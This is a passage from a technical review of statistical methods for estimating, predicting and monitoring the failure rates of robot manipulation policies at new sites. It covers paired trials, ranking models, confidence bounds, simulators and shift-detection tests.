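| SmolVLA | 10/25 | 11/25 | 9/15 | 8/15 |
| π0 | 14/25 | 12/25 | 10/15 | 9/15 |
| π0.5 | 18/25 | 17/25 | 11/15 | 10/15 |
| All four | 49/100 | 48/100 | 33/60 | 30/60 |

No pair of results differs by more than two successes, and the average difference is one. If the runs were independent, differences of two or three would be typical. The results probably agree this closely because the reference images were used to repeat the same starting positions, which partly determine whether a run succeeds.

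With 25 runs on each copy, the comparison could easily miss a true drop of 20 percentage points for a single policy. Huang and colleagues also chose the tasks with the highest success on the original set-up, which tends to inflate the original figures slightly. This might account for the small overall fall from 82 successes to 78.

These results support applying a failure rate measured at one site to another when people have deliberately made the two sites alike. They don't provide an estimate of how much ordinary sites differ, because the light box, the overlay and the calibration are meant to remove those differences. Changes within the original box had a larger effect than moving to the copy. Across the eight kinds of task that had both familiar and altered versions, π0.5 succeeded in 22 of 40 familiar runs and 14 of 40 altered ones. For example, when the task was to lift a bowl a set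 number of times, it succeeded in two of five runs with a familiar number and in none with a new one.

### Seven institutions and a ranking

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let conditions vary freely while comparing seven generalist policies at seven academic institutions that all use the same type of robot arm. In each of 612 comparisons, an evaluator arranged a scene and made up a task, then ran two randomly assigned policies from closely matched starting positions without knowing which was which. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and stated which one did better.

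A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The formula uses only the difference between abilities, so adding the same amount to every policy's ability changes no prediction. We therefore can't work out from the abilities how often any policy fails.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 95% of tasks at one laboratory and policy B in 90%. At a second laboratory with harder tasks, A succeeds in 19% and B in 10%. If the two policies succeed or fail independently, A wins 68% of the comparisons in which only one policy succeeds, at both laboratories. Preferences between them would look the same at both sites, although A's failure rate is 5% at the first and 81% at the second.

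Atreya and colleagues extend the model by adding groups of tasks that differ in difficulty and adjustments for policies that do unusually well or badly on a group. The method infers these groups from the preferences, and they do not correspond to laboratories. This version ranked the policies more accurately than the basic one, but it does not estimate a failure rate for a site.

An analyst who instead averaged each laboratory's progress scores could not tell from a low average whether the room was difficult or the evaluator had chosen ambitious tasks. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Progress scores also leave out some of what people care about. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the scores, for instance because both policies finished the task but one was faster or more decisive.

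The results suggest that even a ranking can transfer poorly from a narrow test. To get a reference ranking, the evaluators ran all seven policies on every task, a total of 4,284 runs. A conventional evaluation, with 17 standard tasks and 44 runs per policy, matched this reference less well than RoboArena's paired comparisons did. This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference uses the same scenes and tasks as the paired comparisons. An operator could reasonably use the ranking to choose which policy to try first, but would need on-site trials to learn how often it fails.

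### Another robot of the same model

Failure rates can also differ between two robots of the same model because of small variations in hardware and calibration. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes policies that learn from experience pooled from up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. People first train a policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practise to improve it, and training gives extra weight to successful actions from situations similar to those that preceded failures.

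The final policies ran on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step.

| Task | Robots in training | First test robot | Second test robot | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 16 | 60/60 | 59/60 | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 58/60 | 60/60 | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 58/60 | 59/60 | 97.5% |
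| Stool assembly | 32 | 57/60 | 55/60 | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 59/60 | 59/60 | 98.3% |

This is good evidence that the policies do not rely on quirks of the robots used to train them. Such reliance is a real danger. An earlier phone-charging policy, trained with human corrections on a single robot, succeeded in one of 120 trials on the test robots. Training with the same method on eight robots raised the success rate to 59%. One possible reason for the difference is that the single-robot policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

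Testing two robots cannot show how common it is for units to work badly with the policy. If 78% of all units did, two chosen at random would still both work well 5% of the time. An operator who wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of units work badly would need to test 59 randomly chosen robots and find that all of them work well.

The published counts give some evidence that individual robots differ. The eight-robot phone-charging policy succeeded 43 times out of 60 on one test robot and 28 times on the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 200. But the study tested 54 trained policies on both robots, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one such gap would appear by chance alone.

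Applying the homogeneity test to all 54 pairs uses the evidence better. If the two robots were equivalent, the expected chi-squared sum would be 54, and a sum as high as the observed value of about 77 would occur about 2% of the time. However, neither robot was better in every case. With a different training method for phone charging, the counts were 45 and 54, in favour of the robot that had done worse before. The effect of using one robot rather than the other seems to depend on the policy, so an operator should check it again after a policy update.

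During the 96-robot training run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most. The robots' workstations may also have differed. The run had 30 faults in 660 robot-hours, or about one every 22, from causes such as lost network connections and faulty joints. A buyer needs this fault rate as well as the success rates, because a robot that packs 98% of phones correctly may still stop once a day.

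### Twenty trials in the new home

An operator who can run a policy in the new environment can measure its failure rate there directly, though usually from only a few trials. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, calculate a lower confidence bound on the success rate from such trials. Their method requires no knowledge of the policy's internals or training data.

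Suppose the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 90%, but a robot with a lower true rate could have had a lucky run. The usual bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the success rate p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of 5%:

P(18 successes) + P(19) + P(20) = 0.05

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each number of successes in 20 trials. For example, the probability of exactly 18 successes is P(18) = 190 × p^18 × (1 − p)², where p is the robot's true success rate. At p = 0.717, P(18), P(19) and P(20) are about 0.038, 0.010 and 0.001, which add up to about 0.05. The operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 71.7% of the time. Its failure rate could be as high as 28%, nearly three times the observed 10%.

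This bound is slightly too cautious because the number of successes has to be a whole number. Vincent and colleagues remove the excess caution by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and solving

(1 − U) × P(18) + P(19) + P(20) = 0.05

With U = 0, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound of 71.7%. It rises to 74.2% with U = 0.5 and 78.4% with U = 1. Among methods with the same confidence level, the randomized bound underestimates the true rate by the least on average, so it needs fewer trials to reach a given precision. But a supplier and a customer with the same 18 successes could draw different values of U and get different bounds. A supplier could also cheat by drawing U repeatedly. For a single decision about one site, the fixed Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to defend.

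More trials tighten the bound. With 90 successes in 100 trials, it is about 84%. With 20 successes in 20, it is 86%.

Both versions require independent trials under unchanging conditions. Vincent and colleagues advise setting the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before testing begins. Stopping as soon as the results look good violates these requirements, as does continuing while the room darkens at sunset.

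Which homes the bound covers depends on where the trials took place. If all 20 were in one kitchen, the 71.7% bound applies only to that kitchen. If the operator ran one trial in each of 20 randomly chosen homes, it applies to the average success rate across the population those homes were drawn from. If the operator ran ten trials in each of two homes, the bound is not valid for homes in general, because trials in the same home share its drawers and lighting.

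### More homes or more trials

Suppose the success rate varies between homes with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ. A developer tests m homes, chosen at random, with n trials in each. The average success rate over all the trials then has the variance

τ²/m + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/(mn)

The first term comes from the choice of homes and the second from chance in individual trials. Repeating trials in the same homes increases n, which reduces only the second term. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation between homes of 10 percentage points, 60 trials give the following results:

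| Homes × trials in each | Standard error of the average, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 × 60 | 10.6 |
| 3 × 20 | 6.8 |
| 6 × 10 | 5.5 |
| 20 × 3 | 4.3 |
| 60 × 1 | 3.9 |

Even a million trials in a single home would leave a standard error of 10 points. Ten trials in each of three homes, as in the π0.5 tests of each task, give a standard error of 7.7 points if each trial is scored as a success or failure. Running ten times as many trials in those homes would lower the standard error only to 6.0 points.

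One trial in each of 60 homes gives the most precise average, but the developer cannot tell from a single success or failure whether a home is difficult or the robot was unlucky. The developer therefore cannot estimate τ, which measures how much homes differ, or say how bad the next home might be. Estimating τ requires repeated trials in each home as well as a good number of homes.

Travel also costs money. If moving the robot to another home costs as much as C trials, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from about

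n = √( C × (μ(1 − μ) − τ²) / τ² )

trials in each home. With the figures above and C = 10, this is about nine. Ten trials per home was therefore a sensible choice for π0.5 under these assumptions, and any extra money would be better spent on more homes than on more trials in the same three.

A buyer who cares about only one home should run all the trials there. To calculate how much evidence from other homes should count, we can describe the variation in success rates between homes with a beta distribution, as we did with a gamma distribution for the STRANDS interruptions. A mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points correspond to 7.2 imaginary successes and 0.8 imaginary failures, so the evidence from other homes counts for at most eight trials in the buyer's own home, however many homes the developer has tested. If the robot then succeeds in only five of its first ten trials in the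 new home, the estimate falls to 12.2/18, or 68%.

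## Predicting failure under conditions not yet tried

Trials in a new home measure how often a robot fails under the conditions at the time. The same home may later have different lighting, a new tablecloth or a visitor standing at the counter, and nobody can run twenty trials in every such condition. Some researchers therefore try to predict how well a policy will work in a condition before testing any robot in it.

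### Editing pictures of familiar scenes

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, make these predictions from edited photographs. Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses. Their method, RoboART, is for policies that rely mainly on camera images:

1. The tester chooses a condition, such as blue lighting or a person beside the table.
2. An image-editing model adds that condition to about 100 pictures from the start of ordinary runs. It makes four versions of each picture, and a second model picks the most accurate one or rejects them all.
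3. The policy's neural network turns each edited picture into a long list of numbers. The tester measures how far this list is from the lists for the most similar familiar pictures.
4. The tester sets a threshold for this distance using unedited pictures. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the distance that 35% of the unedited pictures exceed.
5. The predicted success rate is the share of edited pictures that stay within the threshold. If 80 out of 100 exceed it, the prediction is 20%.

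Step 4 makes the prediction correct for ordinary conditions. For any other condition, the method assumes that the success rate falls as the scene becomes less familiar to the policy's network.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on two policies that pick up objects from a table, each of which normally succeeds about 65% of the time. The twelve new conditions were three colours of light, three colours of tabletop, four unfamiliar objects that partly hid others, a person close to the table and a different table height. They ran at least 20 real trials per policy in each condition, more than 500 in total. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person nearby made little difference.

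The predicted and actual rankings of the conditions had a correlation of 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. Majumdar and colleagues consider errors of this size roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. Perfect predictions would differ from the results of 20 trials by at most about 9 points on average, so chance could plausibly explain the first policy's error but not the second's. The researchers also used different settings for the two policies, such as the number of similar pictures in step 3. If they chose these settings after seeing the trial results, the errors for a third policy would probably be larger.

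RoboART cannot detect changes that do not show in a picture, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Its lighting edits do not move the shadows, and it uses only the first moment of each run.

Unfamiliar scenes are also not always difficult. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, tested two monitors that flag unfamiliar camera images, which raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. Their own method raised false alarms in 19%. It measures how much the next movements predicted by two separately fine-tuned copies of a policy differ. This difference, measured at the start of a task, also helped predict which of ten simulated tasks would be hard for a policy, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 for three policies. But the score is not a probability, so it can rank tasks by difficulty but can't give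 a failure rate.

### Running a policy inside a video model

RoboART predicts success without letting the policy act. A physics simulator like the one in ROBOGATE lets the policy act, but someone has to build a digital model of every object. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a video model, which needs only a starting picture.

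One method uses a version of Veo 2, Google's video generator, fine-tuned on recordings of robots. The model receives the policy's proposed movements and images from the robot's four cameras, then generates images of what would happen next. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

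Choromanski and colleagues created new conditions by editing the starting picture to add a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then rebuilt these scenes with real props to check the predictions. The whole study included over 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot.

For the best policy, the model predicted that soft toys would matter least, coloured cloths more and unfamiliar objects most, and the real trials showed the same order. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only four kinds of change. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The videos also suggested that many of the failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the robot reached for a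 more familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

However, the predicted success rates were too low, in ordinary conditions as well as new ones. One likely reason is that the video model handles contact with small objects poorly. In one video, an extra object appeared while the gripper was holding another. Errors like this could make a grasp fail in the video when it would have worked in reality.

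Other video models may make the opposite error and predict success rates that are too high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 100 recordings from a standard robot dataset and 100 of failed runs. The models reproduced the failed runs less accurately on nearly every measure. Tu and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on successes tend to generate outcomes that look like successes. Because the direction of the error may differ between video models, an operator cannot apply one standard correction to all of them.

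Tu and colleagues trained their own video model to represent failures better. They altered the movements from successful runs, for example by opening the gripper too early, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered movements and looked physically plausible. The trained model's estimates of the success rates of six policies from the RoboArena ranking had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. But the model received the movements that each policy had made in the real sessions. Those movements are unknown for a condition nobody has tried, so this result does not show how well the model would predict failures there.

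### Rankings and rates

Like Amazon's models of pick success, a video model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it always predicts 60% of the true success rate:

| Condition | Real success | Predicted success | Real failure | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy added | 90% | 54% | 10% | 46% |
| Large toy added | 85% | 51% | 15% | 49% |
| Coloured cloth | 70% | 42% | 30% | 58% |
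| Unfamiliar object | 40% | 24% | 60% | 76% |

The order is correct and the correlation is 1, but the predicted failure rate for the first condition is more than four times too high. An error that affects all conditions in the same way cancels out when we compare them, but remains in each individual rate. Ranking is also easier when the conditions differ greatly, as they did when the table height changed. Two conditions with failure rates of 2% and 3% are much harder to rank.

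A risk assessment needs the failure rate under each condition, because a site's overall failure rate depends on those rates and on each condition's share of exposure. A ranking of the conditions provides neither.

A ranking shows where real trials would be most useful. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART ranked worst for one policy. After retraining, the policy's success rates were two to seven times higher in those conditions, and two to five times higher under the other colours of light and tabletop, for which there were no new demonstrations.

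If a reliable ranking identifies the worst of twelve conditions, an upper bound on the failure rate there also applies to the other eleven. Sixty trials in that condition without a broken glass would give a 95% upper bound of 5% for all twelve, while testing each condition separately would take 720 trials. With a rank correlation of only 0.7 or 0.8, it would be wise to test several of the conditions ranked worst. The ranking must also be for the kind of failure being bounded, because the condition with the most missed grasps may not be the one with the most broken glasses.

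### A vocabulary for changed conditions

These methods can assess only the conditions that a tester thinks of. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic list of changes to consider, called ★-Gen. It classifies changes to a task the robot knows, such as "put carrot on plate", by whether they affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the movements it needs to make. These effects can combine in seven ways, which Gao and colleagues divide into 22 types of change.

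| What changes | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 | The sink is another colour, or the camera has moved |
| Instruction | 5 | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Movements | 2 | The carrot looks the same but is heavier |
| Image and movements | 5 | The counter is higher |
| Instruction and movements | 4 | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Image and instruction | 1 | An object has a new colour, and the instruction names the colour |
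| All three | 1 | A courgette replaces the carrot |

★-Gen helps with the weakest row of the sample warehouse domain, which listed only "typed English requests". A developer could use it to separately count rephrased requests, spelling mistakes, references to an object's colour or size, and references to its position relative to other objects.

The taxonomy also shows what a test leaves out. LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that Römer and colleagues use, varies the camera position, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. None of the seven changes makes an object heavier or more slippery. A policy trained on empty bottles could therefore do well on the whole benchmark and still drop a full one.

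Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to test three openly available policies on four kitchen tasks and 55 variations. The policies generally performed better under changes to the image alone than under changes that required different movements, although moving the camera was an exception. This fits the RoboART trials, in which changing the table height reduced performance more than adding a person to the scene.

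They also checked whether policies that did well on one type of change did well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 between types that affect only the image, −0.07 between types that affect only the instruction, and 0.02 between types from different categories. Good results with misspelled requests are therefore weak evidence that a policy will understand rephrased ones, and results with coloured sinks are weak evidence of how it will handle either kind of request. These correlations are very uncertain because the main comparison included only three policies.

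The taxonomy does not supply failure rates, and this comparison gave each policy only five trials per variation, too few to estimate them precisely. Even five successes out of five would leave a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Gao and colleagues also focus on one change at a time, so their results do not show what happens when the counter is higher and the carrot is heavier at the same time.

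Retraining can affect a policy's performance unevenly across types of changed conditions. When one policy was trained on a much larger collection of robot data, its average success rate under changes affecting both the image and the movements rose from 22% to 48%, but it did not improve significantly when the camera was moved. An operator therefore cannot scale all the old failure rates by the same factor after such an update.

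### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated trials are easier to run in large numbers than real ones, but their results are biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) combines the two in a method called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects a large set of predictions, here the simulated results, with a small set of real measurements.

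The operator first draws a large random sample of situations from the conditions of interest and simulates all of them. The robot then attempts a random subset in reality. Each real trial therefore has a simulated partner with the same object in the same position. The estimate of the real success rate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the pairs

If the robot succeeds in 80% of all simulated trials, but its real success rate in the paired trials is 10 points lower than its simulated one, the estimate is 70%. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for small samples and requires only that each result lie between known limits, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success.

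The interval is narrower than one from the real trials alone only if the simulator predicts individual results well enough. If real and simulated results have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2(1 − ρ) × variance of the real results

The difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results only when their correlation, ρ, is above 0.5. Below that, correcting the simulator adds more uncertainty than the simulator removes.

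Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up and placed about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. One of the two policies had learned to handle only a tomato, and the other was π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
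|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include a fourth starting position, which was difficult in reality and in simulation. The correlation vanished without that position. The simulator showed that the fourth position was harder than the others but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

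For the tomato policy, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 19 to 16 percentage points. More simulation helps only to a limited extent, because uncertainty about the correction depends on the number of real trials. When Badithela and colleagues resampled their π0 simulations up to 50,000 times, the interval had almost stopped narrowing by 5,000.

The guarantee also requires the real trials to be a random sample from the target conditions. Suppose an operator simulates a new warehouse but takes all the real trials from an old one. The error in the estimate, apart from chance, is then

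(real − simulated success at the old site) − (real − simulated success at the new site)

If the simulator predicts 80% success at the new site, and real success at the old site was 5 points below the simulation, the estimate is 75%. But if the new site has worn suction cups, which the simulator doesn't model, real success there might be 20 points below the simulation, or 60%. The interval around 75% would not account for this larger gap. An operator can therefore use SureSim to run fewer real trials at a new site, but not to skip them entirely.

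Even the original experiment met this requirement only approximately. The extra simulated objects came from online collections because no large set of real objects with matching digital models was available. Badithela and colleagues removed those with no counterpart among the real objects, but the toy items still had to represent the full range of objects the robot might meet.

### Harmful events that are too rare to pair

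SureSim estimates average performance, for which 60 trials usually include both successes and failures. Serious harm is much rarer, and a simulator may miss it. The probability of harm in a task can be no higher than

probability of harm in simulation + probability of harm in reality but not in simulation

The second part has to come from real trials. If the robot harms nobody in 60 paired trials, the 95% upper bound on that part is 3/60, or 5%, even after a million harmless simulations. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless real trials, which would support the same claim without a simulator.

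Simulation is more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for estimating how often it occurs. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and ambiguous requests, then ran their best policy on them in the video model. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The researchers recreated these scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

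Two such failures are enough to show that the policy needs more safeguards, but they do not show how often it would cause harm. Choromanski and colleagues selected the scenes for their danger, so the share that went wrong would not match the share in ordinary use. A lack of failures would not be reassuring either, because the videos last only eight seconds, too short to reveal a hazard such as a cloth slowly heating on a stove. The weakness Tu and colleagues found in reproducing failed runs could also make a video model miss some accidents.

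An operator can estimate the rate of harm by multiplying the frequency of dangerous situations by the probability of harm in each. The frequency can come from site records and the probability from staged trials. Suppose video from the site shows a hand close to the target object in one task out of 1,000. If the robot then completes 300 staged trials with a dummy hand and never touches it, the upper bound on the probability of contact is 1% per situation, or 1 in 100,000 tasks. Establishing the same bound through ordinary use would take about 300,000 tasks without contact.

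This calculation treats the frequency of one in 1,000 as known, and it covers only the hazard the operator staged. The staged trials must also resemble the real situations, just as SureSim's paired trials must come from the target conditions. A dummy hand lying still on the table provides little evidence about a child who suddenly reaches for the same block.

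## Detecting that a robot fleet has left its tested conditions

Trials before deployment cover the conditions expected at a site. Those conditions can change later even when the robot stays the same, for example when a warehouse replaces its lamps or a supplier switches to glossier boxes. To detect such changes, an operator can check whether measured conditions are still within their documented ranges, test whether the robot's inputs still resemble the reference data, and count failures.

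| Warning | Earliest it can appear | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A variable leaves its written range | At the first reading outside the range | Unlisted variables, and permitted conditions that become more common |
| Inputs differ from the reference data | After about a dozen runs | Changes that the sensors do not register |
| The failure rate rises | After several failures, which can take thousands of hours | Small rises, and dangers that have not yet caused a failure |

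A range check needs only a sensor and a limit. It would warn at once if the sample warehouse robot picked up 110 kg, but it would miss a rise in the robot's time on damp ramps from 0.25% to 2% of its hours. Control limits can help detect such a rise because they mark how far a count normally varies, so a count outside them suggests a real change. In a case study of hospital robots, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets control limits on weekly delivery requests and classifies weeks outside them as abnormally busy or quiet. An abnormal week may change the operational profile, but the number of requests does not show whether the robots fail more often.

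Some harmful changes are invisible to a camera, and some obvious ones are harmless. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured how often a small vision-language-action model failed at ten simulated kitchen tasks under various changes:

| Condition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% |
| Blue walls | 15% |
| Dimmer light | 27% |
| Darker objects | 30% |
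| Camera moved by 5 cm and 5° | 37% |
| Worn gripper fingers | 38% |
| Dimmer light and darker objects | 53% |

The experimenters chose blue walls as a harmless change and set the strength of each single harmful change to bring the failure rate as close to 40% as possible, so the figures don't show how much harm such changes usually do. A test on camera images would probably flag the blue walls, although chance could explain the small rise in failures there. It could miss the robot's worn fingers, which don't show in the image. Counting failures would reveal the wear, but only after several more failures.

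### Testing whether new images differ from old ones

An early test for changed inputs comes from Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*. It relies on the fact that if nothing has changed, nobody can tell new images from old ones except by luck. The test works on one image from each run:

1. The operator sets aside a random sample of images from the original conditions.
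2. A small neural network trains on pairs of the remaining images to pick the later one in each pair.
3. After each new run, the network receives an image from that run and one from the set-aside sample, and predicts which is newer.
4. A correct prediction multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by about 1.46. A wrong prediction multiplies it by 0.54.
5. The new image joins the training data, the network trains again, and the process repeats from step 3.

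After n runs with S correct predictions, the score is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

While conditions stay the same, correct and wrong predictions are equally likely. The two multipliers, 1.46 and 0.54, average 1, so the score's expected value stays at 1. A score with this property, called a martingale, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Luo and colleagues therefore raise the alarm at 100, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 1% however long the test runs. From a score of 1, thirteen correct predictions in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

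The test was tried on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre of a runway. When the camera's angle was changed, as if something had knocked it, the test raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 runs. In 300 trials with the angle unchanged, it raised two false alarms.

A second experiment, with a real robot, shows why a test on inputs can be more useful than a count of failures. The robot had to navigate to a docking target, and the researchers stuck one more white strip over the target after each run. The input test raised an alarm at run 21, but the robot didn't fail until run 30, so a count of failures would have stayed at zero until then.

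The score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If a change is so subtle that the network is right only 60% of the time, the score tends to fall and the alarm will probably never sound. For the same reason, pooling images from many robots can hide a fault in one of them. If one robot in a fleet of 50 has a camera knocked out of place, only one image in 50 looks different, and a test on the whole fleet's images would miss it. A separate test for that robot could find the fault after about 22 of its runs, if the test worked as well as in the simulation.

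The choice of reference images also affects when the alarm goes off. In another experiment, the reference contained only images from mornings and afternoons, and the alarm went off about 14 runs into the evening. To avoid an alarm every evening, a warehouse should include complete days in its reference and compare each new image with one from the same time of day.

The method also assumes that runs are separate events and that conditions change slowly compared with the rate of new runs. It cannot stop a robot in the middle of a run. A large fleet can still benefit when conditions change quickly, because many robots supply new runs at the same time.

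### Finding out what changed

An alarm from this test shows that the images have changed, but not why. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several tests at once on different parts of the system. For the simulated aircraft, one test used camera images and another the aircraft's distance and heading relative to the centre of the runway. A failing camera makes the images grainy but should leave the aircraft's typical positions unchanged, while a new airport changes both.

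Two tests detected camera noise after 14.9 runs on average and a new airport after 21.7. With a third test added for image brightness, camera noise set off the image test after 15.5 runs and the position test after 26.2. The new airport set off the position test after 16.4 runs and the image test after 22.7. Both tests eventually gave an alarm in either case, so the diagnosis depends on which alarm came first. The first alarm correctly identified the change in every trial for camera noise and the new airport, and in 89% of trials for brightness.

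Those results apply only to changes the researchers had built a test for. If a warehouse has tests for noise and brightness and someone installs a mirror, one of those tests may still give the first alarm, and staff would then replace a working camera.

### Predicting that a single run will fail

A warning that a robot is about to drop a glass must come within seconds. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm during a run when two conditions occur together.

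One sign that a robot has left its tested conditions is that its observations look unfamiliar. To measure this, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network on images from successful runs. It copies them well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. Another sign is that the policy is uncertain what to do. FIPER samples many movements for the same observation and measures their entropy, or how scattered they are. If the robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the samples may form two tight groups, and the policy still counts as fairly certain even though the groups are far apart.

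FIPER adds up each measure over recent steps and compares it with a threshold based on successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Requiring both measures to exceed their thresholds helps it ignore unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle. In tests on three simulated and two real tasks, the results depended heavily on the rule for raising an alarm:

| Alarm rule | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
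|---|---|---|
| Both measures, simple thresholds | 91% | 35% |
| Both measures, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% |
| Either measure, simple thresholds | 100% | 95% |

The simple thresholds gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning. Their average accuracy on failed and successful runs was 78%, and correct alarms came 30% of the way through the maximum run length. But Römer and colleagues can prove a limit on false alarms only for the stricter thresholds, and only under familiar conditions. Their trials also included successful runs under unfamiliar conditions, which may be why the stricter thresholds flagged 16% of successful runs when the target was 1% to 10%.

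These error rates matter more when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 5% of 1,000 runs, the first rule flags about 46 of the 50 failures and 332 of the 950 successes, so only 12% of its alarms are correct. This may be acceptable if an alarm pauses the robot for a second, but not if it calls a technician.

A robot can also fail while its movements are consistent. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) therefore monitors task progress as well as inconsistent movements. Monitoring progress could catch a robot that keeps repeating a useless action.

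Changes at a site can make the monitor unreliable. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms, in which the task or the policy version switched without warning. A monitor trained before the switch initially had a 62% chance of scoring a failed run above a successful run of the same task. After the switch, the chance fell to 54%, little better than a coin toss. Adjusting the last layer of the monitor's network after each run raised the chance to 66%. The adjusted monitor was no better than the unadjusted one in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 it reached 71%, compared with 51% for the unadjusted one. The adjustment required the outcome of every run, which is the same information an operator needs to track the failure rate.

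### Detecting a higher failure rate

Suppose a robot normally has 1 hazardous event per 1,000 hours and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 3. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the two rates explain the record. After k events in T hours, the Poisson formula gives

likelihood ratio = 3^k × e^(−0.002T)

Each event triples the ratio, and each 1,000 hours of operation divides it by 7.4. While the true rate is 1, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, like the score in the image test. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 and sets off a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

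If the rate is 3 from the start of the test, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.003 × ln 3 − 0.002 = 0.0013 per hour

The log-likelihood ratio has to reach ln 100, or 4.6, which takes roughly 3,550 robot-hours. A single robot working 16 hours a day needs 222 days, while a fleet of 50 needs 4.4 days if all the robots change at once. By then, about 11 hazardous events have occurred, 7 more than expected at the old rate. With a larger fleet, detection takes fewer days, but about the same number of events occur first.

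The test can miss smaller increases in the failure rate. The ratio tends to fall when the true rate is below 1.82 per 1,000 hours, so the test would probably miss an 80% increase from the old rate of 1. At a rate of 2, detection takes over 23,000 hours. The test also treats the old rate as known. If the operator estimated it as 1 from a short record but it was 2 all along, the alarm will probably sound even though nothing has changed.

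The ratio falls while the failure rate is unchanged, which delays detection of a later rise because the ratio first has to recover. Each unchanged day adds about 0.7 days to the delay. After 30 such days, the fleet of 50 would need about 25 days to detect the rise instead of 4.4. A method called CUSUM avoids this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

With the reset, the threshold controls only how long the test takes to raise a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) explain in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that tests of this kind will eventually raise one even if nothing ever changes. With one update a day and a threshold of 100, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 days. Guaranteeing an average of at least ten years requires a threshold of 3,650, which increases the time to detect a change from about 3,550 hours to about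 6,330.

### One changed site among ten

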